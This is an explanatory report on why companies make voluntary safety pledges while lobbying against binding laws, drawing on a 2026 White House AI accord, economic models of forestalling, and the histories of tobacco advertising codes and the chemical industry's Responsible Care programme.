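# Voluntary safety pledges and lobbying against binding rules: what earlier industries show about AI companies' commitments

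## Why companies pledge safety and fight safety laws at the same time

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. The same day, one senator's objection blocked a bill that would have required AI developers to give a government board access to new models at least 45 days before release, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

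Companies in many industries have promised to regulate themselves while they, or groups they fund, lobbied against laws that would have forced them to act. American cigarette makers were doing this in the 1950s. Economists and political scientists study such promises as industry self-regulation. Some companies did what they had promised and more, while others used the promise mainly to delay binding laws.

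The coincidence of dates proves little about the six signers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, and Roll Call's account does not say that any company asked for the objection. What AI companies have lobbied for is a separate question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

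### Pledges, rules and lobbying

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or industry to act in a certain way, and it includes no legal penalty for breaking it. Some pledges are conditional. For example, a company may promise to pause training an AI model if tests show a particular danger. Many AI companies have put conditional pledges into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

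A binding rule is a law, regulation or contract that someone other than the promiser can enforce. Contracts count because a company can bind itself without waiting for a legislature, as clothing brands did in the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, a factory safety agreement with trade unions. Enforcement usually works through a sanction for breaking the commitment, such as a fine, expulsion from a group, a damages award or a higher insurance premium. Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is a pledge because a moral bond carries no such sanction.

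Lobbying is an attempt to influence what legislators and regulators do, either directly or through a trade association. A company may lobby against having any rule on a subject. It may accept that a rule is coming and lobby to weaken it, for example by raising the size at which firms are covered or by extending deadlines. It may lobby for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Or it may lobby in support of a rule. Companies also spend on elections for the same purposes. In the United States, they often do so through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.

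Federal preemption is the hardest of these to judge from outside. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A company that backed such a draft would be asking both for a new national rule and for the removal of existing state ones. Whether that amounts to more regulation or less depends on what the draft and the state laws each require.

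Corporate support for a rule should also be interpreted carefully. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation. Trump and Congress are not rushing* (2026) that technology executives were asking for regulation, with little response from Washington. Such requests may be sincere, but they can also benefit a company commercially, since a firm that already pays for safety work gains when the law makes its rivals pay for it too.

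### Just enough restraint

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, gives the standard economic account of why firms make pledges. It models pollution control as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers, who want less pollution, then decide whether to enter politics. Entering takes effort and money before they have won anything, because they have to find one another, inform themselves and raise funds. If they do enter, both sides spend money on influence, and the outcome determines how strict the law will be.

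The firms anticipate whether consumers will campaign for a law. If organising is so expensive that nobody will campaign, the firms can safely do nothing. As organising gets cheaper, the regulatory threat (the perceived chance that government will impose a rule if the industry does not act) grows, and the firms have to offer more to keep consumers from campaigning. If the offer costs less than the law would, the firms restrain themselves just enough to make campaigning for a law not worth the effort. This is called forestalling, which means using a pledge to make a law less likely, later or weaker.

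Suppose campaigners value the cleanup a law would bring at 50 but would have to spend 20 to win the law, for a net gain of 30. If companies voluntarily offer a cleanup that campaigners value at 30, the campaigners have no reason to push for the law. The voluntary cleanup is worth 20 less to them than the one the law would bring, and that difference equals what they save by not campaigning.

A weaker outcome for the environment can still be a good bargain, because the campaigners end up no worse off, the firms avoid the stricter law, and neither side wastes money on a political fight. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett give conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once one counts the cost of influencing policy. The important condition is that the firms' early step must not weaken the campaigners' prospects in a fight. If those prospects stay as good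 as before, the campaigners accept the offer only when it is at least as good as fighting. If the early step weakens them, perhaps because legislators now see the problem as half solved, the campaigners may settle for less than they would have won had the firms done nothing, which leaves the public worse off.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on two other assumptions, that consumers can see how much the firms have cleaned up and that the firms cannot undo it. These are reasonable for a filter fitted to a chimney, but much less so for a promise about how a company will behave in two years, which outsiders may be unable to check and the company can withdraw once the campaign ends. The bargain also protects only people who could have campaigned, and not those who are harmed but have no political voice.

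The three economists tested one part of the account on American data. Firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups, a stand-in for the threat of regulation, was higher. The result fits the theory, but places with many conservationists may also have more demanding customers and neighbours, who could push a factory to clean up even if no law was likely. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, lists boycotts, lawsuits and protests alongside the threat of legislation as pressures that lead firms to regulate themselves, so a pledge can be aimed at customers and neighbours as well as lawmakers.

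### A worked example

The model explains why a firm would make a pledge. An example with invented figures can show why it would also lobby. A firm faces a law that would cost it 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected cost is 60. The firm can make a pledge, lobby against the law, do both or do nothing.

| What the firm does | Cost of doing it | Chance the law passes | Expected cost of the law | Total |
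|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Pledge only | 20 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| Lobbying only | 5 | 40% | 40 | 45 |
| Both | 25 | 10% | 10 | 35 |

Companies do best financially by both pledging safety and lobbying against a safety law when each lowers the law's expected cost by more than the company spends on it. The pledge reduces support for the law, and lobbying reduces it further. Lobbying meets this condition very easily. If the law would cost a company 100 and lobbying costs 5, lobbying pays for itself if it lowers the chance of passage by more than five percentage points. A pledge that costs 20 has to lower it by more than twenty.

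Pledging and lobbying together is best for the firm but produces the least expected safety spending. This assumes that everything the firm spends on the pledge or on complying with the law goes into safety. Expected safety spending is then 60 if the firm does neither, 40 if it only pledges (the 20 pledged, plus a 20% chance of 100), 40 if it only lobbies, and 30 if it does both. However, spending is only a rough measure of safety, and a clumsy law could waste much of the 100.

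If the threat of a law later falls to 10% for other reasons, such as an election that changes the legislature or fading press coverage, dropping the pledge leaves the firm with an expected cost of 10. Keeping it costs at least 20, even if the pledge removes every remaining chance of a law. A firm that considers only costs will therefore drop the pledge, even if its managers made it sincerely and have not changed their minds about the danger. A sanction for dropping the pledge would have to cost the firm more than 10, and possibly much more, to make keeping it worthwhile.

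The weakest number in the table is the fall from 60% to 20%, which depends on a pledge reducing support for a law, an effect researchers have tested in experiments. If legislators notice both the pledge and the lobbying, they might stop believing the pledge, and the 10% in the last row would then be too low.

### Other reasons for doing both

A firm can object to a particular bill without objecting to binding rules in general. It is difficult to write good rules for a technology that few people understand, and in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford makes this a main argument for starting with voluntary measures. He cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects, the opposite of what the law was meant to do.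 Cruz's stated objections on 29 September were of this kind. He said the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. Any opponent of a bill can find fault with its drafting, so this explanation is more believable when the firm proposes different text and then supports a bill that contains it, and less believable when the firm finds an unacceptable flaw in every bill.

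Companies often lobby through trade associations, which depend on dues from members who are free to leave. Lenox observes that many of these associations mainly lobby to keep down the cost of complying with regulation, and that running a self-regulation programme is a very different job. An association that wants to keep all its members has reason to take a position that even the most reluctant can accept. A company may therefore pay for lobbying that goes further than its own managers would. This only partly excuses the company, because it can disagree publicly or resign from the association.

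Companies may also pledge safety and fight safety laws because the people who write safety policy and the people who lobby legislators usually work in different departments and are rewarded for different things. A safety team can sincerely believe in a pledge while the policy office works to stop a law requiring the same conduct, although someone in senior management approves both budgets. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without internal documents, which outsiders rarely see.

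The most favourable explanation is that voluntary practice serves as a trial run for law. Wildeford describes a sequence in which single companies adopt internal policies, governments and industry then agree on broad goals, the practices that work become normal, and legislators finally write them into law. In his example, aviation, airlines adopted technical standards through their associations, and these later formed the basis of federal regulation. The White House Accord contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," in the Associated Press's transcription. A pledge may also acquire some legal force before any statute passes, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. A widely adopted safety practice can therefore become evidence against a firm that skips it.

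Wildeford has some doubts about his own argument, because aviation had decades to move from custom to law and AI may not allow that much time. But the trial-run account can be distinguished from forestalling by how a firm responds to a law requiring what it already does. A firm that is testing a practice for later legislation should welcome such a law, while a firm that is forestalling should resist even that. Both accounts can be true within one industry, or of one company at different times.

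### Free-riding and adverse selection

The discussion so far has covered a firm acting alone, but many pledges cover an entire industry. These bring their own problems, which Lenox describes using environmental programmes. Outsiders usually cannot tell a clean factory from a dirty one, so they judge the industry as a whole, and one company's accident or good work affects the reputation of all its competitors. That reputation is then a commons, like a fishery, because every company benefits from it whether or not it helps to maintain it.

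This invites free-riding, which means enjoying the good name that a shared pledge brings without doing the work. A firm can free-ride by never joining, or by signing and then doing little. Lenox calls the second kind laggards. They can do more damage than firms that never join, because they carry the programme's badge.

Companies with poor safety records have the strongest motive to join a respectable voluntary code, because it protects them more than it protects companies with good records. After an accident, they can point to their membership in court as a sign of due care. Where nobody checks applicants or expels offenders, a pledge therefore tends to attract the worst performers. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it. Members also have less reason to be careful once the code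 protects them, a problem known as moral hazard.

Some groups have dealt with these problems by punishing members who break the rules. Lenox recounts that in some New England lobster fisheries, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean shut out merchants who broke their commercial code. Modern companies cannot sabotage a rival's plant, and competition law limits their use of collective fines or boycotts. A firm facing punishment under a voluntary programme can also leave it. Some sociologists expect shame and professional norms to keep firms compliant instead, but Lenox doubts it. He concludes from his research on the American chemical industry that programmes run by trade associations work only as well as their explicit sanctions.

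Even so, shared pledges do not always collapse. If enough firms believe that the programme's failure would bring a law more expensive than membership, they may keep paying and tolerate the free-riders. That keeps the pledge going for as long as the threat lasts, though competition can weaken it in the meantime. Wildeford argues that AI companies might all prefer that everyone took care, but that a company that takes less care can move faster and spend less, which puts pressure on the others to follow.

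### When a pledge holds

A pledge holds when the company does what it promised, on time, and goes beyond what it would have done without the pledge. Often the evidence covers only some of these conditions, and an honest verdict is limited to those. For example, it may be clear that a company published the report it promised, but not whether its conduct changed.

Outside verification, by someone who has access to the necessary facts and whom the company does not control, makes it fairly easy to establish whether the company did what it promised and when. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the pledge. The Associated Press noted that some steps in the White House Accord were things the companies already did in some form or had promised before. A company can fully keep such a promise without changing anything. The best evidence comes from comparing firms that signed with similar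 firms that did not, but few industries allow a clean comparison.

Even if a firm keeps its pledge, the public may not be better off. In the worked example, the firm could keep its pledge perfectly and expected safety spending would still be half of what it was before the firm tried to stop the law.

The most instructive industries on these points are tobacco, chemicals, CFCs, cars, food, online advertising, nuclear power and garment manufacturing. Lawsuits, regulators and researchers left unusually full records of them, and they allow comparison because some had inspectors, deadlines or penalties while others had none. Full records often exist because something went badly wrong, while a promise that a company quietly kept may leave hardly any trace. These histories can show how pledges come to hold or fail, but they are not a random sample, so the share of broken promises among them can't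 be used to estimate how likely the next pledge is to fail.

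## Tobacco: promises made to hold off regulation, 1954 to 1970

American cigarette makers made their first joint promise about health after sales fell. Medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and popular magazines had reported the findings. By July 1953, cigarette consumption was about 11% lower than a year earlier, according to *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the industry's advertising. That December, the heads of the biggest companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response.

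### The Frank Statement

The tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on 4 January 1954 as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities. The most specific pledges in the text that PBS reproduced concerned research. The companies would fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

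The immediate danger to the companies came from frightened customers and lawsuits. A 1953 paper in Hill & Knowlton's files reads, "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it". The companies were not yet trying to stop a particular law. Calfee (1985) notes in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* that the federal government took no position on smoking and health before 1957.

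The companies did set up the committee, and they funded research through it and its successor for four decades. But Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies chose the scientific board and appointed nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease. The board's first chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 trial that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke. He had refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no studies comparing disease rates in smokers and non-smokers. In a 1989 survey, only one in six scientists funded by the successor body said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

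The companies therefore kept their promise to fund research but mostly avoided the question smokers wanted answered. They broke their promise of openness more plainly. In 1955 Little told a television interviewer that if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". At R.J. Reynolds, a sponsor of the Frank Statement, the chemist Claude Teague had already reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman identified several potential carcinogens in the smoke from the company's Camel cigarettes. In 1962 Rodgman wrote that much of the department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material.

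Some of the executives may have meant what they signed. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said that many officials in 1953 thought the claims about lung cancer would eventually prove false. This defence gets weaker with every year that the companies' own scientists reported otherwise, and the companies kept saying until the end of the 1990s that the link was unproven. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying association, described the strategy of the previous twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought it had worked well in court and in politics.

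### The advertising code of 1964

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, released a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer and chronic bronchitis. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, quickly proposed a rule requiring health warnings in advertisements and, from 1 January 1965, on cigarette packs. Within a month of the FTC's hearings, the industry announced a voluntary Cigarette Advertising Code, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Time magazine called it "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften," the FTC's controls. Pontius adds that a decade of complaints about cigarette advertising had already been pushing the companies toward such a code, and that the report finally prompted them to act.

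The nine companies that adopted the code accepted detailed limits on advertising to the young, which Pontius reprints:

- No advertising in television programmes, radio programmes or publications "directed primarily" to people under 21, in comic books, or in school and college media.
- No free samples for anyone under 21, and no samples or promotions on campuses.
- Models who were at least 25 and looked it.
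- No athletes, and no celebrity testimonials with special appeal to the under-21s.
- No suggestion that smoking was essential to success or sexual attraction.

The word "primarily" still allowed a company to advertise during a programme that millions of teenagers watched, as long as the programme was aimed mainly at adults.

On paper, the code's enforcement was strong. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator. Neither he nor his staff could work for a tobacco company or own shares in one. Companies had to submit advertisements to him before use, and he could demand documents, publicise violations and charge up to $100,000 for each one. The code called this liquidated damages, a sum that parties to a contract agree in advance will be owed if one of them breaks it. But only the administrator had a right to sue, so a health agency or a smoker's family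 could not enforce the code if he chose not to act. It is unclear whether Meyner ever imposed a fine.

Accounts differ on how well the companies followed the code, partly because they cover different periods. Calfee, an economist at the FTC, writes that most observers thought the companies followed it in most respects almost as soon as they published it, and that testimonials by athletes and other celebrities stopped. Pontius studied advertisements up to 1965, the code's first year in force, and concluded that the code had not changed the main thrust of cigarette advertising. Both can be right, since a company could drop the athletes and still present smoking as attractive. Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed 32 years in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* and found that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions in letter and in spirit.

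### Why Lorillard left

The first company to leave the 1964 code did so over tar, the residue in smoke that researchers suspected of causing cancer. Between 1957 and 1960 manufacturers had competed by advertising low tar and nicotine, and by Calfee's account the average levels in American cigarettes fell by more than a third. In 1960 the FTC, which thought such claims implied unproven health benefits, persuaded the companies to stop making them, and the decline slowed sharply. The 1964 code kept tight limits on these claims.

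In 1966 the FTC reversed itself and began to encourage tar and nicotine figures in advertising. Lorillard's filter brand Kent had suffered under the restrictions, and the company was about to launch a new low-tar cigarette. It immediately told Meyner that it no longer considered itself bound by the code. He got eight other manufacturers to promise to stay, but American Tobacco, which also sold low-tar brands, soon followed Lorillard out. The $100,000 charge could not prevent these exits because it applied only to companies still subject to the code.

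Lorillard's defection was odd because the company left in order to tell smokers more. Calfee uses this history to argue that the FTC's own restrictions harmed smokers and may have helped the manufacturers as a group. A company that advertises less tar reminds everyone that tar is dangerous, so an agreement to keep quiet protects the whole industry's sales. This is a serious concern for any pledge that limits what competitors may say about safety. The argument's weakness is that it assumes cigarettes with less measured tar were safer. Smokers who switched to them tended to puff harder or smoke more, and a federal court later found that these cigarettes had no significant health benefit.

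Richards and colleagues report that the industry "quietly dismantled" the code's administrative and enforcement provisions soon after adopting them, and left them out of the 1990 revision. Throughout, the industry continued to cite the code as evidence that it promoted tobacco responsibly.

Time inferred the purpose of the 1964 code from its timing, but industry officials wrote down the purpose of a later code in Lebanon. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter about devising a voluntary code that would set out every marketing freedom the law still allowed and "can be used as a demonstration of responsibility with Government". A few years later, when health officials discussed an advertising ban, industry planners proposed keeping a list of "reasonable concessions" ready and hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many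 years. These documents come from another country and three decades later, so they are only indirect evidence of what the nine American companies intended, but they show people in the same industry treating a voluntary code as a way to avoid a law.

### The labeling Act of 1965

Congress took up cigarette warnings in the spring of 1965, when the code was only months old. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the industry brought in physicians who disagreed with the Surgeon General's committee and testified that there was no real evidence of harm. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act on 27 July. From January 1966, every pack had to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". A second EBSCO reference article describes the law as a compromise between health advocates and the industry, with a milder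 warning than some alternatives.

The companies gained more from the rules the Act blocked. It barred the FTC from making rules on cigarette advertising for four years, a period Congress later extended to 1971. It also barred states and cities from regulating cigarette labels and advertising, the same kind of federal preemption now at issue in the fight over state AI laws. The FTC had wanted warnings in advertisements as well as on packs, but advertisements did not carry them until 1972, when the six major manufacturers signed a settlement with the agency.

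How much the code contributed to this result is hard to establish. Richards and colleagues show that the industry based its case against local, state and federal oversight on the code, and EBSCO's account of the FTC rule says the companies wanted Congress to see the agency as an obstacle to self-regulation. But Congress might have passed a similar Act without any code. The order of events fits a code meant to forestall regulation, since Lorillard and American Tobacco left within a few years after the Act removed most of the threat from the FTC and the states. Yet Lorillard also had a commercial reason for leaving, and "soon after" is too vague to show whether the industry dismantled the enforcement provisions before the Act or because of it.

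The moratorium bound the FTC but not the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. In 1967 the FCC required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give time to the case against smoking, and in 1969 its *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* proposed banning the commercials entirely. Congress passed a broadcast ban in 1970. The companies had held off federal advertising rules for about five years, then lost radio and television advertising, which the 1964 code had allowed.

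### United States v. Philip Morris

In September 1999, the US government sued the major cigarette manufacturers, using their old promises as evidence. It sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case for nine months without a jury and ruled in August 2006. In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she wrote that she had made over 4,000 findings of fact and concluded that the government had proved the existence of an illegal racketeering enterprise by "overwhelming evidence".

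The court traced the scheme to the December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel. The blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces the court's finding that, for about fifty years, the companies maintained their public positions on disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes to protect themselves from legal claims over smoking and health.

To establish fraud, the government had to prove a scheme to deceive, not just a broken promise. The companies argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them and that they had fulfilled them over the following decades. Internal papers like Rodgman's made this hard to believe, because the court could compare what the companies told the public with what their own scientists told them. Broken promises are easier to challenge under consumer-deception law, which the FTC later used to enforce online privacy promises.

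The remedies mostly concerned speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* prohibited the companies from making further false statements about cigarettes and from using terms such as "light" and "low tar". It required them to publish corrections on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand smoke, and to keep their internal documents online for ten years. It also barred them from rebuilding the research council or the Tobacco Institute, but expressly left them free to lobby.

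Kessler could not order the companies to give up their profits because an appeals court had already ruled out that remedy. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the outcome a "largely moral victory". The one notable fine came before the trial and was unrelated to promises made to smokers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that Philip Morris had to pay $2.75 million because eleven of its senior executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents.

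The judgment came 52 years after the Frank Statement. A higher court upheld the finding of liability and nearly all the remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals in 2010. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. That was more than sixty years after the promises they were meant to correct.

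### How far the case applies elsewhere

Kessler's fraud findings apply only to companies that knew of a harm and hid it. They would not cover a company that pledged safety and lobbied against a safety law but was honest about both. An outsider in 1954 could not have known whether a tobacco company sincerely doubted that smoking was harmful or was lying, because the evidence was in company files, and most of it became public only through lawsuits decades later.

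The events of 1964 and 1965 are a better guide to other industries because the companies' strategy did not depend on secrecy. After the Surgeon General told the country that cigarettes cause cancer, the companies offered a code that they could leave, and obtained a law that stopped the FTC and the states from doing more. Any industry facing an expensive rule could try the same thing.

Even so, cigarette makers had an unusually strong motive to resist. A scientist at Lorillard wrote in 1978 that the smoking habit "can never be safe", so a company that took the Frank Statement literally would have had to stop selling its main product. Most industries can make their products or factories safer and stay in business, so they can keep a safety pledge much more easily.

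## Chemicals: what Responsible Care changed at American plants

In the late 1980s, the American chemical industry's trade association promised through a programme called Responsible Care that its members would run safer and cleaner plants. Federal law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could later compare members' emissions with those of companies outside the programme.

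### Bhopal and the six codes

In December 1984, about twenty tons of poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least 3,000 people and injuring some 200,000 (Gunningham, *Policing Pollution*, 1994). Americans had already begun to distrust the chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so Union Carbide's accident hurt the reputation of the whole industry.

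The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care from its Canadian counterpart in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Gunningham writes that the industry wanted to restore public faith and "take the heat out of demands for stricter government regulation". He also thinks that the larger companies wanted more than publicity. They could not hide explosions, so they had reason to conclude that their image would improve only if they improved their plants.

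The programme had six codes, covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, emergency planning with local communities, and the care of products after sale. Together they listed over 100 management practices for companies to set up, but did not specify what results to reach. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

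Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any single company was doing, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but never did, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure, however.

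The association had reasons to be lenient: competition law limited what it could do, it risked losing members' dues, and its board consisted of executives from the companies it was supposed to discipline.

### Members and non-members, 1987 to 1996

King and Lenox, two business-school researchers, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of plants' emissions. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the participants were large and owned about a third of the plants.

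The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, for each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its reported emissions. This let them compare a small plant in a fairly clean business, such as industrial gases, with a large plant in a dirtier one, such as synthetic fibres.

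Members tended to be bigger, more specialised in chemicals and better known, judged by whether business students recognised the company or its brands. They were also dirtier than other firms of their size and branch of the industry. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but most of the 1990 members had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined to use the programme as cover. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out, as were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones rushing to leave.

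After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the normal year-to-year variation in firms' improvement. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. This test is stricter because it removes any fixed differences between firms, but it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

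In a comparison of the years before and after the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap did remain under the stricter test. Responsible Care may have mainly improved non-members' performance, by drawing the attention of neighbours and campaigners to them. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was.

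### Why the comparison is hard

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction. Members could also claim to be doing better than their rivals. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. But the members had started out dirtier, and a dirty plant usually has cheaper improvements left to make.

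Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members can still mislead after adjusting for size, branch and starting point. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut and wanted advice, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the programme would look less effective than it was. It would look more effective than it was if they had already decided to clean up. Nobody can tell in advance which bias is larger.

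The data are also flawed. Plants report their own emissions, so a member that measures more carefully will look dirtier than a careless non-member. The register does not record how much a plant produces, so researchers use its number of employees instead. If a plant automates, its pollution per employee rises even when its pollution per ton of product does not. King and Lenox had employee numbers for only one year and estimated the others partly from a production index that plants supply. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger distrust that index, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

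Because companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, the two economists looked for reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied, which economists call instrumental variables. In their example, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. A Dow plant in Louisiana would then become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, and comparing plants like it with similar non-member plants comes closer to an experiment. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

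The method fails if the outside reason affects pollution in some other way. For instance, Dow might learn in New Jersey how to cut emissions and then do the same in Louisiana. The economists' statistical checks found no sign of this, but such checks cannot rule it out.

Their final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the estimate implies that membership set a plant back roughly four years, not that members' pollution rose by 15.9% over the period.

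The exact figure is less reliable than its direction. In the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final estimate was a 15.1% increase, which is outside that range. Because the estimate changed so much with the sample and the method, it is weak evidence that the programme did harm. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. In the draft, the economists could attribute a significant reduction to the programme in only about 1% of the cases they examined at members' plants.

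### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care had much better results on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The reduction was 85.9% for accidents that involved process safety or a breach of the codes.

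These numbers also depend on the method. When the economists matched each member's plant with a non-member's plant that had looked about equally likely to join, they found only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the first estimate. They estimated that this reduction still saved $180 million a year. Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure over pollution has no effect of its own on accidents, which is questionable if companies respond to that pressure by replacing leaky old equipment.

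The same programme could well have reduced accidents without reducing routine emissions. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while people may not notice a steady release of solvent unless they look it up in a federal register. Companies therefore had more to gain from keeping a promise to prevent accidents than from keeping one to cut emissions. On this evidence, members kept their Responsible Care commitments in part. They adopted the codes and probably had fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise, but there is no good evidence that they polluted less.

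### Adding outside auditors

From 1994, members could ask for a review of their management systems by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had procedures such as a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether they worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. According to Nash, about half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

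In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, described the arguments in a 2006 article. Some members feared that paperwork would replace ethics, and others objected to the expense during a downturn. Some said nobody had shown that such systems improved performance. Supporters answered that progress had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders gave the programme little credit without independent oversight. Laws had also grown stricter, and by the association's own estimate the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002.

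King believes that his research with Lenox helped bring about the change. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that attributed a direct role to the research, and says that the industry responded constructively after some initial resistance. The research can't have been the only cause. Industry leaders were already calling the programme's performance disappointing by 1998, before the study came out. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification to an international environmental standard, and Ford was sceptical of the association's own reviews.

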